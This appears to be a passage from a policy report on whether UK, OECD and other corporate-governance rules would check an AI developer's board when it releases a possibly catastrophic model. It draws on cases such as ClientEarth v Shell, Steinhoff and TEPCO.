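There is a strong case that a developer's filter for blocking requests for help in making a pathogen is a material control. According to RSM's *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code*, the examples in the FRC's guidance include controls over risks from new technologies such as AI. The guidance also mentions risks that threaten a company's solvency or reputation. If the filter failed and caused the disaster in the release example, the company would lose everything, so the filter would be material even to a board that cared only about shareholders. The same reasoning applies to the security that protects a model's weights from theft.

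The board chooses the controls, though, and the FRC says in its *Provision 29 Mythbuster* that it will not give an opinion on whether a company has chosen the right ones or the right number. Most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50. They do not have to list these controls in the annual report or describe how they tested them, and the FRC expects the whole account to take no more than two pages in most cases. A reader of the report might therefore never learn whether the board had included the pathogen filter.

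The level at which the board defines a control also matters. Instead of the filter, the board could choose "management reviews every model before release" as the control. That control works as long as the review takes place, even if the reviewers approve a dangerous model.

"Effective" is a loose standard too. The FRC wants reporting to take account of each company's risk appetite. If the board has accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, controls that hold the risk at 0.1% count as effective. The board could honestly sign the declaration while society still faced an expected loss of $10 billion.

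Companies also assess their controls as of the balance sheet date. If thieves exploited a security flaw in March to copy a model's weights, and the company repaired the flaw by December, the control would be effective on 31 December. The FRC does not expect companies to report a failure that they fixed before the balance sheet date, even though the thieves would still have the weights. It does expect them to cover problems that became public during the year. A company could therefore leave out a theft that it had kept quiet, and few outsiders could notice the omission.

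### The release decision under both layers

Section 172 leaves the board free to release the model or to hold it back. Release has an expected gain of $4.5 billion for the company, and directors who honestly believe it is best for shareholders may go ahead once they have considered the community. They may also refuse if they honestly believe that a reputation for recklessness would cost the company more in the long run. They could justify the $1 billion of extra safeguards in the same way, even though, on these figures alone, the safeguards lower the company's expected result by $0.6 billion. A cautious director can cite the section when a shareholder complains, but it does little to restrain a director who wants to release the model.

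A board that never discussed the $10 trillion would have broken its duty to have regard to the community. But the official notes imply that the directors would not be liable for the omission if they would have released the model anyway because release was still best for shareholders.

Before a release, the Code would mainly help by getting information to the directors, through the confidential channel and whatever arrangement the company has for hearing from its workforce. It would not add a decision rule. It does not reserve product releases for the board, and none of its provisions calls for a safety assessment.

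Disclosure would be slow after the release. If a developer with a December year-end released the model in February 2027, its declaration would describe the controls as they stood on 31 December 2027, and shareholders would probably read it around March 2028. The same report would contain the section 172(1) statement, where the board could write that it had considered the model's effects on society, without mentioning any probability or the safeguards it turned down.

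### ClientEarth v Shell

Directors owe the section 172 duty to the company. As Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*, only the company has a right of action if directors breach it, so stakeholders cannot sue. Since the directors normally decide whether the company goes to court, it rarely sues them while they remain in office.

The derivative claim is the way around this, and the best-known attempt to use one for a stakeholder cause concerned climate change. ClientEarth, an environmental law non-profit, held 27 shares in Shell. On 9 February 2023 it filed a derivative claim against the oil company's directors, according to CMS's *ClientEarth's derivative claim against directors for alleged breaches of duties to address*. It argued that their climate strategy breached section 172 and the section 174 duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. It also relied on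 a 2021 Dutch court order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, which a Dutch appeal court has since overturned.

A shareholder needs the court's permission to continue such a claim. Francis Taylor Building's *ClientEarth v Shell plc* explains that, at the first stage, Mr Justice Trower asked whether ClientEarth would get permission with no answer from Shell and with its own evidence taken at its "reasonable highest". This test is generous to the claimant, but a court must refuse permission if it is satisfied that someone acting to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. Mishcon de Reya's *Heavy duties* adds that the court considers discretionary factors and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter.

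Trower refused permission on the papers on 12 May 2023. ClientEarth asked for a hearing, and he refused again on 24 July, in the judgment that the High Court's *ClientEarth -v- Shell* (2023) records. He gave several reasons:

- **Specific duties.** ClientEarth had argued that the general duties implied narrower ones, such as a duty to give climate risk appropriate weight. The judge rejected this, because the law leaves it to directors to weigh the factors.
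- **Evidence.** There was no generally accepted method for a company like Shell to reach its targets. ClientEarth had not shown that the directors' approach was one no reasonable board could have taken.
- **Motive.** The size of ClientEarth's holding suggested that it was pursuing its own policy aims more than the interests of the company.
- **Other shareholders.** Large majorities had voted for Shell's climate strategy. The investors who wrote in support of the claim held well under 1% of the shares.

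He concluded that ClientEarth had failed even on its own evidence, because a person acting in line with the statutory duty "would not seek to continue" the claim (DAC Beachcroft, *ClientEarth v Shell*).

### What a claim about AI risk would face

A shareholder who challenged the release of a dangerous model would face most of the same obstacles. The claim would be about harm to the company, and in the release example the company gains on average unless the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. The claimant would have to show that no reasonable director could have put the chance below 1%, or that releasing the model would hurt the company in some other way. This looks hopeless on either expert estimate in that example. Climate science has a far firmer consensus than forecasts of AI catastrophe do, and ClientEarth still could not show that Shell's board had acted unreasonably.

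An AI safety charity that bought a few shares to sue would also risk the finding about motive. A large pension fund would be better placed, but it could press the board more cheaply by threatening to vote against directors.

Timing is a further obstacle. A shareholder could in principle sue before the release, because a derivative claim can concern a proposed act. But ClientEarth waited three months for its first refusal and another ten weeks for its second, and developers often release new models faster than that.

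A claimant would have a better chance by challenging how the board made the decision, for example if the directors had ignored a written warning from their own safety team, hidden a personal interest in the launch, or broken a safety law. Shell's directors had at least adopted a climate strategy and put it to a shareholder vote, whereas an AI developer's board might have no record of discussing the danger. Even then, the claimant would have to persuade the court that the lawsuit was good for the company.

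After a disaster, a liquidator would take control of the bankrupt company and could sue the former directors on its behalf. Any money recovered would go to creditors, including victims with claims against the company. The directors' personal wealth and insurance would cover a tiny fraction of $10 trillion, but the prospect of losing their own money might make some directors more careful than the company's calculation suggests.

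The Code is no easier for outsiders to enforce. The Financial Conduct Authority, which makes the listing rules, can act against a company that fails to report. But the FRC says that considering what the report contains "is for the shareholders of the company". Provision 4 does give shareholders one useful way to press the board. If at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, including one that shareholders proposed, the company should explain how it will consult shareholders and publish an update within six months. Investors with a fifth of the votes could therefore get a public response on AI safety, though not a change in policy.

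### What the FRC has found

The FRC's annual review of a sample of about 100 companies gives some evidence of the Code's effects. In the 2023 review, 84 of the 100 companies said that they had reviewed the effectiveness of their controls, 69 reported on whether the controls were effective, and 57 went beyond financial controls. Only 27 covered all their material controls, although boards were already supposed to review all of them under the 2018 Code. For an AI developer, the omitted controls would probably be the ones that mattered, because safeguards against misuse are operational controls.

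A year later, reporting had improved little. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) found that 25 companies did not say clearly, or at all, whether they had reviewed their controls. Hinks (2024) reports that only one in 10 companies have 'good' internal controls reporting. Reporting on culture was also thin. Forty-six companies made no direct reference to how they promoted the culture they wanted, and only four described what the board itself had done.

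Preparation for Provision 29 has since increased. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that more than half the sampled companies mentioned it. In the FRC's newest review, published in November 2026, 92 of the 100 companies reported some preparation (FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026)). The number of companies mentioning AI rose from 86 to 95, and 68 considered AI within their risk frameworks. Hardly any of these companies build frontier models, so their concerns are more likely to be data leaks and unreliable software than mass casualties.

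The same review found that the number of companies departing from at least one provision fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, partly because directors' pensions came into line with those of the workforce, then rose to 39 in 2026. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and the annual review of the board's performance. The Code is specific enough on these matters that a departure is clear, but it is not that specific about how a company should treat a dangerous product. The FRC also found that reports often described what the board had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

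### Changes under way

The Code has not changed in 2026, apart from Provision 29 coming into force, but the government has abandoned its Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill. The bill would have required boards to give a formal statement on internal controls and replaced the FRC with a regulator able to punish directors for serious failures in financial reporting and audit. Provision 29 partly covers the statement on internal controls, on a comply-or-explain basis, but nothing replaces the proposed powers to punish directors. In January, a minister told a parliamentary committee that the government wanted "the most streamlined and proportionate" reporting regime in the world (Baker, 2026, *Introducing the modernisation of corporate reporting*).

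The UK Government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026) followed in September with detailed proposals. The government would replace the section 172(1) statement with a description of the resources and relationships that matter to the company's own long-term success. The annual report would be primarily for investors and creditors, and directors would include social and community matters only where these were financially material. The section 172 duty would remain, but there would be less public record of whether boards complied with it.

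The government also proposes to drop a rule that bears more directly on the decision to release a model. Certain large companies, including listed ones with more than 500 employees, must currently describe products and services that are "likely to cause adverse impacts" on matters such as society and human rights, where this is relevant and proportionate. A board could already argue that a 0.1% chance of disaster is not "likely". Without the rule, it would only have to decide whether the danger was a principal risk to the company. The government asks whether very large companies should report specifically on how they manage cyber security, which might reveal something about how developers protect model weights, but it suggests no equivalent for the dangers of AI.

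The consultation closed on 30 November 2026. In *Modernising Corporate Reporting*, Slaughter and May expects the government to publish the outcome by the end of May 2027 and no changes to take effect before that summer. The first declarations under Provision 29 will therefore appear while companies still have to publish section 172(1) statements, so readers can compare the two for at least one annual reporting season.

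## The G20/OECD Principles and the OECD's complaint procedure for multinationals

The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance are the closest thing to a worldwide governance code, but no company has to report against them. The OECD wrote them to help policymakers and regulators improve their own rules for companies, such as company law or a stock exchange's listing rules. The OECD's member governments adopted the current version in June 2023, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed it that September.

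The OECD has a separate document for companies themselves, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct. The Guidelines are voluntary, but people who own no shares in a company can complain to a government office if they think the company has not followed them. Neither the King Code nor the UK Code gives non-shareholders a similar way to complain.

### How the Principles reach companies

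The OECD first published the Principles in 1999, after the first UK code and the first King Report, so early influence ran partly from national codes to the OECD. The Principles now influence national rules as well. In *Influential OECD Principles of Corporate Governance updated endorsed by G20*, Slaughter and May expects the 2023 revision to influence regulation across countries aligned with the OECD. The World Bank assesses countries' corporate governance against the Principles. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, includes them among its key standards for sound financial systems.

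All this matters most to governments that want to reassure foreign investors. The United States belongs to both the OECD and the G20, but neither of its main stock exchanges has a stakeholder code, and neither the World Bank nor the Financial Stability Board can make them adopt one. The Principles change little for the six American developers in the first section's table.

### Sustainability and resilience

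The biggest change to the G20/OECD Principles in 2023 was a new chapter on sustainability and resilience, which absorbed an older chapter on stakeholders and uses climate change as its main example. According to Slaughter and May, governance rules should give companies and investors incentives to manage risks in a way that contributes to "the sustainability and resilience of the company". A company's resilience does not ensure that the people around it are resilient too.

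Under this chapter, boards should consider material sustainability risks when they guide strategy, risk management and internal controls. Information is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence an investor's assessment of the company's value, or a decision to invest or vote. A 0.1% chance that a model will bankrupt its developer might well pass this test. But in the release example, the test covers only the company's $500 billion and excludes the other $9.5 trillion of damage.

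Under the notes to the chapter, a materiality assessment may also consider matters critical to the workforce and other key stakeholders, and the company's influence on "non-diversifiable risks", which investors cannot avoid by spreading their money across many companies. An AI catastrophe would be one such risk.

Suppose a pension fund owned the same small percentage of every company in the world. Releasing the model would gain those companies $5 billion in total, with a 0.1% chance of disaster. If companies bore more than half of the $10 trillion loss from a disaster, their expected loss would exceed $5 billion, and the fund would be better off if the board held the model back. So a regulator that adopted this optional part of the Principles could bring much of the harm to outsiders into a company's disclosures, but only where that harm also reduced investors' returns. If most of the loss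 consisted of deaths and ruined homes, even this fund might favour release.

On directors' duties, the Principles are closer to enlightened shareholder value than to King V. Directors should act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders, "taking into account the interests of stakeholders". Companies should respect the rights that stakeholders have by law or agreement, and stakeholders should be able to obtain redress if a company violates those rights. This gives the public little protection before a disaster, because few people have a legal right not to be exposed to a small risk from somebody else's AI model. The Principles are more useful to employees, who should be free to report illegal or unethical practices to the board or the authorities without suffering for it.

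### The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises

The Guidelines date from 1976 and are recommendations from governments to companies. The governments that adhere to them include the United States, the UK and France, but not China.

Under the Guidelines, a company should carry out due diligence by identifying, preventing and mitigating the harm it might do to others, and accounting for how it deals with that harm. In its commentary, the OECD (2023) explains that a company can make this part of its ordinary risk management only if the process "goes beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the enterprise itself", so due diligence would cover all $10 trillion.

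The commentary also states that due diligence should cover reasonably foreseeable misuse of a product as well as its intended use. A company contributes to harm if it substantially facilitates someone else's harmful act, even if that person is an individual consumer. A developer therefore could not answer a complaint about weak safeguards simply by pointing out that a terrorist, not the company, had made a pathogen.

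The OECD advises companies to put particular effort into prevention before and at the point of sale when their products are hard to control afterwards. Published model weights fit this description.

### From complaint to final statement

Each adhering government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. There are 52 of them. Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can complain about a company operating in or from the contact point's own country. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) describes five steps:

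1. If the complaint involves more than one adhering country, the contact points agree which of them will lead.
2. The lead contact point makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination.
3. If it accepts the case, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation.
4. It publishes a final statement, with or without an agreement. The statement may contain recommendations and, in some countries, a determination of whether the company observed the Guidelines.
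5. It follows up on any agreement or recommendations.

A company can refuse to take part in the complaint process. *The OECD Guidelines for MNEs on RBC* (2024), by Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, calls the process voluntary but notes that governments expect both sides to engage in good faith. If the company stays away, the contact point can still examine the complaint and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine the company, order compensation or stop it from selling a product. A few governments add their own penalties. Canada, for instance, can withdraw its diplomatic support for a company's business abroad, but a frontier developer could probably manage without that support.

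Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record. They closed 56 cases that year, after accepting 30 and turning down 26. They accepted 86% of complaints from non-governmental organisations, compared with 39% of those from individuals. A safety charity with a well-documented complaint would thus have a fair chance of getting past the initial assessment.

Only seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement. In the cases without agreement, the most common reason was that the company had declined mediation (39%, down from 59% in 2024). Nearly all the final statements in these cases contained recommendations, and seven contained determinations, all against the company. Contact points also published six follow-up statements on earlier recommendations. Two companies had carried out the recommendations in full, two had carried out none, and in the other two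 cases the contact point reached no conclusion.

Accepted cases took 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14. Some complaints take even longer to produce a result. In January 2022, the UK contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had failed to do proper due diligence on a member accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. Bonsucro and the complainants reached an agreement three years later, almost six years after the original complaint.

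Critics want governments to do more. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, thinks contact points have not been effective enough and that the 2023 improvements to the procedure are largely optional. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* takes a similar view of the revised procedure.

### Complaints about technology companies

No publicly reported complaint appears to concern catastrophic risk from AI, and none of the cases described in the OECD's report for 2025 is against a frontier developer. The information and communication sector, which includes AI companies, accounted for thirteen of that year's complaints, nearly double its usual share.

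A recent complaint against Uber gives some idea of how a complaint about AI might go. In April 2021, an alliance of drivers' unions complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber's treatment of drivers, including how it blocked them from the app. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025, the contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways, one of which concerned its deactivation of drivers, given the risks of algorithmic decision-making. Uber is an American company, so a complaint against an American AI developer would not necessarily have to go through the US contact point. This could matter because the US contact point has traditionally not issued determinations. In 2025, though, the contact point in the company's home country usually led when the problem had arisen in another adhering country.

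The other case concerned harm that third parties might do with a company's technology. Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, decided to sell its business in Myanmar to a Lebanese investment group, and 474 civil society organisations complained. In December 2025, the Norwegian contact point found that Telenor had not done enough due diligence on human rights. It recommended that the company keep working towards a scheme to help people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. A developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards also gives others an opportunity to do harm. But the people at risk in Myanmar were a fairly definite group, unlike the potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

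The complaint procedure can sometimes reach Chinese developers too, even though China does not adhere to the Guidelines. In September 2025, the French contact point found that Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer, had failed to observe several provisions. Shein, which had taken part in mediation, disputed the findings.

### The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), published in February, explains what due diligence means for companies that develop, supply or use AI. It is voluntary, like the Guidelines, but contact points can use it when they decide cases. It also gives complainants something much more specific to cite than the Guidelines.

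Its list of potentially high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Companies should judge the severity of a possible harm by how grave it is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could put it right, and then consider severity together with likelihood. A developer whose model carries both an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one should be able to show that it considers and monitors both. So a board could not dismiss the disaster in the release example as too unlikely to count, though it might under King V.

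The practical examples cover five of the six kinds of decision listed in the first section:

- **Training:** a company that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one.
- **Internal use:** it should consider risks before deployment, including misuse of the model inside the company.
- **Release:** it could widen access gradually as evidence about the risks emerges.
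- **Security:** it could secure the model's weights and set up a programme to detect insider threats.
- **Pausing:** if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, it should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks.

On safety budgets, the guidance has only a general rule that effort should be proportionate to the company's resources and the severity of the harm. Under it, senior management should oversee due diligence on AI, and the company should give the board responsibilities for responsible conduct on AI "more broadly". A company could follow this without its directors ever voting on whether to release a model.

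The OECD presents its examples as options, not a checklist, so a company that skipped one would not clearly have failed to follow the guidance. Companies also set their own risk-tolerance thresholds and may weigh the benefits of deploying a system when they choose safeguards. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch says it is disappointed that the guidance does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI, but still considers it a useful resource.

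### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD also runs a reporting scheme for AI developers. In 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to describe how they carry out these actions by answering a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

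The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed early. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that the reports varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. The OECD has since introduced a second version of the framework, and reports received by 1 September 2026 will inform its next review.

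The questions cover risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. A company can answer them by describing what its managers and safety teams do, so readers may not learn what the board decides or which decisions reach it. The filings are still useful to outsiders because a complainant could compare the procedures a developer describes with what it did before a particular release.

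### The release decision under the two OECD documents

| | G20/OECD Principles | OECD Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | No company directly | No company legally, but governments expect multinationals to follow them |
| What must the board do? | Consider material risks and take stakeholders' interests into account | See that the company does due diligence on harm to others |
| What do outsiders learn? | Mainly what matters to investors | Risks found and steps taken, subject to commercial confidentiality, plus any final statement |
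| Who can enforce? | National regulators, where a country has turned the Principles into rules | Nobody, but any interested person can complain |

The Guidelines are much more useful to an outsider. Unlike ClientEarth in its claim against Shell's directors, a biosecurity charity could complain to a contact point without owning shares, and could argue openly that its concern was the public. It could also complain before anyone was harmed, because due diligence covers potential harm.

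The charity's best argument would concern the $1 billion of extra safeguards, since a company worth $500 billion could hardly call them unaffordable. The charity would have more trouble arguing that the company should not release the model at all, because a 0.1% chance of disaster is not "imminent" harm in any ordinary sense and the company could point to the model's benefits.

But the charity would first have to learn about the problem. Under the AI guidance, companies should publish the significant risks they have found and details of their testing, but they may withhold information for commercial or security reasons. A developer could easily keep the 0.1% estimate and the rejected safeguards to itself. A complaint based on guesswork might then fail at the initial assessment.

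Even a strong complaint would be resolved too late to affect the model it concerned. If the charity filed it on the day of a release in February 2027, a case of average length would end in July 2029, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The charity would do better to complain about the company's general procedure for approving releases, since a recommendation to change that procedure could still affect later models. Contact points already tend to seek policy changes at a company's headquarters.

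A determination against a developer would also give its investors an official finding to cite. The AI guidance suggests that investors file shareholder resolutions or vote against directors where necessary. Musk decides the outcome of shareholder votes at SpaceX, so both measures could fail there.

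## What stakeholder duties have changed at companies outside AI

Under the King Code, section 172 and the OECD documents, a company's directors and managers make the release decision and should consider people other than shareholders. Boards in other industries have worked under similar permissions and duties for decades. The most detailed evidence of how directors used them comes from sales of American companies. There is less evidence about catastrophes, but boards missed a serious danger before both the collapse of Steinhoff in South Africa and the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan.

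### Why directors might not use their discretion

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that directors will seldom protect stakeholders at shareholders' expense, because they gain nothing by it. Shareholders vote on directors and can replace them, while employees, customers and neighbours have no vote. A director with a reputation for pleasing shareholders also gets more offers from other boards.

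Pay pushes directors the same way. Bebchuk and Tallarita studied 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, the association that endorsed stakeholder governance in 2019. Shares made up 56% of the average outside director's pay, and 91% of the average chief executive's pay depended on performance, mostly financial. Only three of the 20 companies tied the chief executive's bonus to a measured stakeholder goal. Marriott gave these goals weights of 1% and 2%, while Duke Energy gave employee safety a weight of 19%. An AI developer could copy Duke, but its pay committee couldn't measure a 0.1% chance of disaster by counting incidents, the way a power company can count injuries each year.

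In the release example, a director with $10 million of shares in the $500 billion company would gain $90,000 on average from releasing the model, and would lose $12,000 by voting for the $1 billion of extra safeguards. Conscience could easily outweigh these sums, as could fear that the director's own family might be among the victims. A founder with $10 billion of shares would lose $12 million by voting for the safeguards. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that conscience is enough in general. If it were, they say, companies would not need to pay executives so heavily in shares.

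Savitt and Kovvali (2021), in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, reply that business leaders have had to focus too much on share prices and quarterly earnings, at the expense of their businesses and society. They say they see this in their daily work. In *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Savitt's law firm, Wachtell Lipton, had already accused Bebchuk of using "cherry-picked data". Savitt and Kovvali concede that a more inclusive model would not solve every problem, but they think that it would help the corporation keep its public legitimacy and that "doing nothing" is not an option. This last point is a little unfair, since Bebchuk and Tallarita want governments to protect stakeholders through regulation and taxes.

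The two sides disagree mainly about what keeps directors from protecting outsiders. Legal permission should change what directors do if they want to protect outsiders but fear their shareholders, but it should change very little if they have no motive to protect them.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also think that stakeholder governance does harm, because the hope that companies will reform themselves delays legislation. *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (2023), a response from critics of stakeholder governance, reports that Kovvali has since challenged this claim as the "stark choice hypothesis". The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe which laws would have passed without the companies' promises. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's worry that reassuring governance might make AI regulators complacent is hard to test for the same reason.

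### What directors negotiated when they sold their companies

More than 30 American states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, communities and other stakeholders when they decide whether to sell the company. Most date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when hostile takeovers were common and trade unions joined managers in lobbying for protection.

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, studied what directors did with this permission when selling listed companies to private equity firms. They chose these sales because private equity buyers have strong reasons to cut costs afterwards. A 2021 draft of the paper covers 110 sales between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million. For each sale, the researchers read the merger agreement and the document sent to shareholders before their vote.

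The directors had room to bargain. The typical sale took about six months from first contact to signature, and in 78% of cases the terms improved along the way. The benefits went to the following groups:

| Group | What it got |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | An average premium of 30% over the earlier share price (median 25%) |
| Executives, as a group | An average of $60.6 million for their shares (median $13.1 million), plus $24.5 million in other payments (median $8.1 million) |
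| Outside directors, as a group | An average of $65.9 million for their shares (median $8.1 million), plus $1.8 million in other payments (median $1 million) |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3% of sales; pay protection for those the buyer kept, usually for about a year, in 68% |
| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one sale |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |

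In a third of the sales, the buyer also committed to keeping the chief executive or other top executives. Ninety-four percent of the agreements expressly barred employees and other third parties from enforcing any promise made for their benefit.

Communities did little better. Bebchuk and colleagues found pledges to keep the headquarters in place or to continue local investment or philanthropy in only a very small minority of sales, and these pledges were vague and communities could not enforce them. When Heinz was sold, the document for shareholders described Pittsburgh as the "global home" of the brand. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

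Nearly all these statutes allow directors to consider stakeholders, whereas section 172 and King V direct them to. Connecticut's statute was mandatory until 2010, but only one sale in the sample came under it, and its terms resembled those of the other sales. One sale is weak evidence, but Bebchuk and colleagues also give a reason to expect no difference. A duty to consider someone's interests, with no rule for weighing them, leaves directors free to decide as they like, and this is true of the codes as well.

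The study has no comparison group of similar sales in states without a statute, and it omits companies whose directors turned a buyer away, perhaps to protect their staff. It therefore shows that directors who sold rarely bargained for stakeholders, but it does not show that the statutes had no effect.

*Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2022) examined 122 acquisitions of American listed companies, each worth over $1 billion, from the first 20 months of the pandemic, when companies were talking about stakeholders more than ever. Like the same researchers' previous study, it found that directors largely failed to protect stakeholders. An earlier version of the 2022 paper, covering slightly fewer deals, put the average premium at 34%, or more than $160 billion in total, at companies that together employed over 400,000 people. That is roughly $400,000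 per employee, so a tenth of the premium would have paid each employee about $40,000, whether or not they lost their job.

They also tested whether protections were scarce because struggling companies could not afford them or because directors feared that shareholders would vote the deal down. Protections were just as scarce when the company was healthy, when shareholders approved by a wide margin, when a constituency statute applied, and when the company had a high environmental and social rating. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that directors mainly lack permission to protect stakeholders.

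A sale is an unusual decision, though, because the directors are usually about to leave and will no longer need the staff's goodwill. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model still needs its researchers, customers and regulators. That should make its board more careful than these sellers were, but only to the extent that those people know about the danger and object. The studies are most relevant to the $1 billion of safeguards because, like severance pay, the safeguards would cost shareholders a modest part of a large gain and nearly all the benefit would go to outsiders.

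### Steinhoff

A governance code did not stop executives at Steinhoff, the South African retailer that collapsed in 2017, from lying to the board. Steinhoff's 2013 annual report, quoted in Fin24's *The Steinhoff Saga*, stated that "our governance structures are in line with King III". King III recommended that most directors be non-executive and that most of those be independent. It also recommended an audit committee of independent directors and an internal audit function. Steinhoff had an audit committee and an outside auditor, Deloitte.

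Over the same period, Steinhoff was inventing profits. The accounting firm PwC later found €6.5 billion of fictitious or irregular transactions between 2009 and 2017. BusinessLIVE's *Steinhoff executives inflated profits by more than R100bn, PwC finds* (2019) reports that a senior executive had instructed a few colleagues to carry them out, often with help from people outside the company. PwC's published summary did not name the people involved, but the full report identifies the chief executive, Markus Jooste, and a group close to him as the masterminds, according to Currency's *Inside the PwC report*.

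King III's checks failed mainly because they depended on information from the people committing the fraud. An audit committee reviews figures that management prepares, and internal auditors work from the company's own records. At Steinhoff, some of those records were false. In one set of transactions worth €820 million, the supporting agreements appeared to have been backdated, according to Business Report (2025). Outsiders also helped make deals look as though Steinhoff had struck them with independent companies.

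The board had a motive to find the fraud, since its chairman, Christo Wiese, was also the largest shareholder and lost much of his fortune. The fraud came to light after Deloitte, which had approved earlier accounts, refused to sign off on the 2017 accounts. An auditor's refusal has force because a listed company must publish audited accounts. King V gives safety assessors no comparable power over an AI model.

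The code did not lead to full disclosure afterwards either. In March 2019, Steinhoff's board had PwC's complete report, about 7,000 pages with annexes, but released only a short summary. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that the *Financial Mail* and the investigative group amaBhungane used South Africa's access-to-information law to demand the rest. The company resisted for five years, until it lost in the Supreme Court of Appeal in December 2024.

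Accounting frauds have happened under every kind of governance regime, so one fraud cannot show that King is useless. But the Steinhoff fraud suggests that a board's statement that it "is satisfied" with its AI oversight is only as reliable as the information managers give it. Managers at an AI developer could mislead directors without forging anything, by choosing which safety tests to run or by showing them the 0.02% estimate and leaving out the 0.5% one. But dozens of employees may see a model's test results, whereas a handful of people could keep Steinhoff's secret. Confidential channels to the board, such as the one under the UK Code, should therefore work better for AI safety than they would have at Steinhoff, provided that the staff who know are willing to use them.

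### TEPCO and the price of ignoring a rare danger

In March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami over Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan had no comply-or-explain governance code at the time, so the resulting litigation tested directors' ordinary duty of care to their company. It is one of the few cases anywhere in which courts have had to decide how seriously directors should take an unlikely catastrophe.

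The main evidence was a 2002 long-term assessment by a government research body, which warned that a massive tsunami could follow a powerful earthquake. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives the predicted height as up to 15.6 metres, about the height of the wave that struck. TEPCO considered countermeasures in 2008, but its executives asked for further study and put off acting.

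In March 2012, shareholders who had campaigned against TEPCO's nuclear plants since an accident in 1989 brought a derivative claim. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 42 shareholders sued five former executives for more than 23 trillion yen, payable to TEPCO. The shareholders argued that the company could have prevented the Fukushima disaster by, for example, putting an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). The Japanese courts let the claim proceed, whereas an English judge stopped ClientEarth's claim against Shell at the outset.

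In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five executives to pay 13.321 trillion yen, roughly $90 billion. Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains that the court considered the 2002 assessment a credible warning. Because an accident could do catastrophic damage, the executives had a heightened duty of care that went beyond obeying the law. They should have foreseen the disaster and acted, rather than simply commissioning more research and waiting.

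The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in June 2025. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the assessment was scientifically uncertain and other government bodies, including the Central Disaster Prevention Council, had not used it in their planning. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view of the assessment when it upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges. The shareholders appealed the civil ruling to the Supreme Court, where it was pending when Hamabe wrote in July 2025.

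The two approaches would give very different results for an AI developer. Suppose the board in the release example has two estimates from competent teams, 0.02% and 0.5%, and no government agency has endorsed either. Under the District Court's approach, the higher estimate would probably be credible enough, given the stakes, to require precautions while the research continued. The High Court's approach would let the board treat that estimate as one opinion among many. Because experts disagree widely about AI catastrophe, directors would then have a defence almost until the disaster happened. An official risk assessment that government agencies used would weaken this defence, which gives a developer a reason to lobby against one.

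The High Court suggested that TEPCO's current directors might be liable if a similar accident happened again. But a rule that holds directors liable only for a second catastrophe is not much use if the first one kills millions of people.

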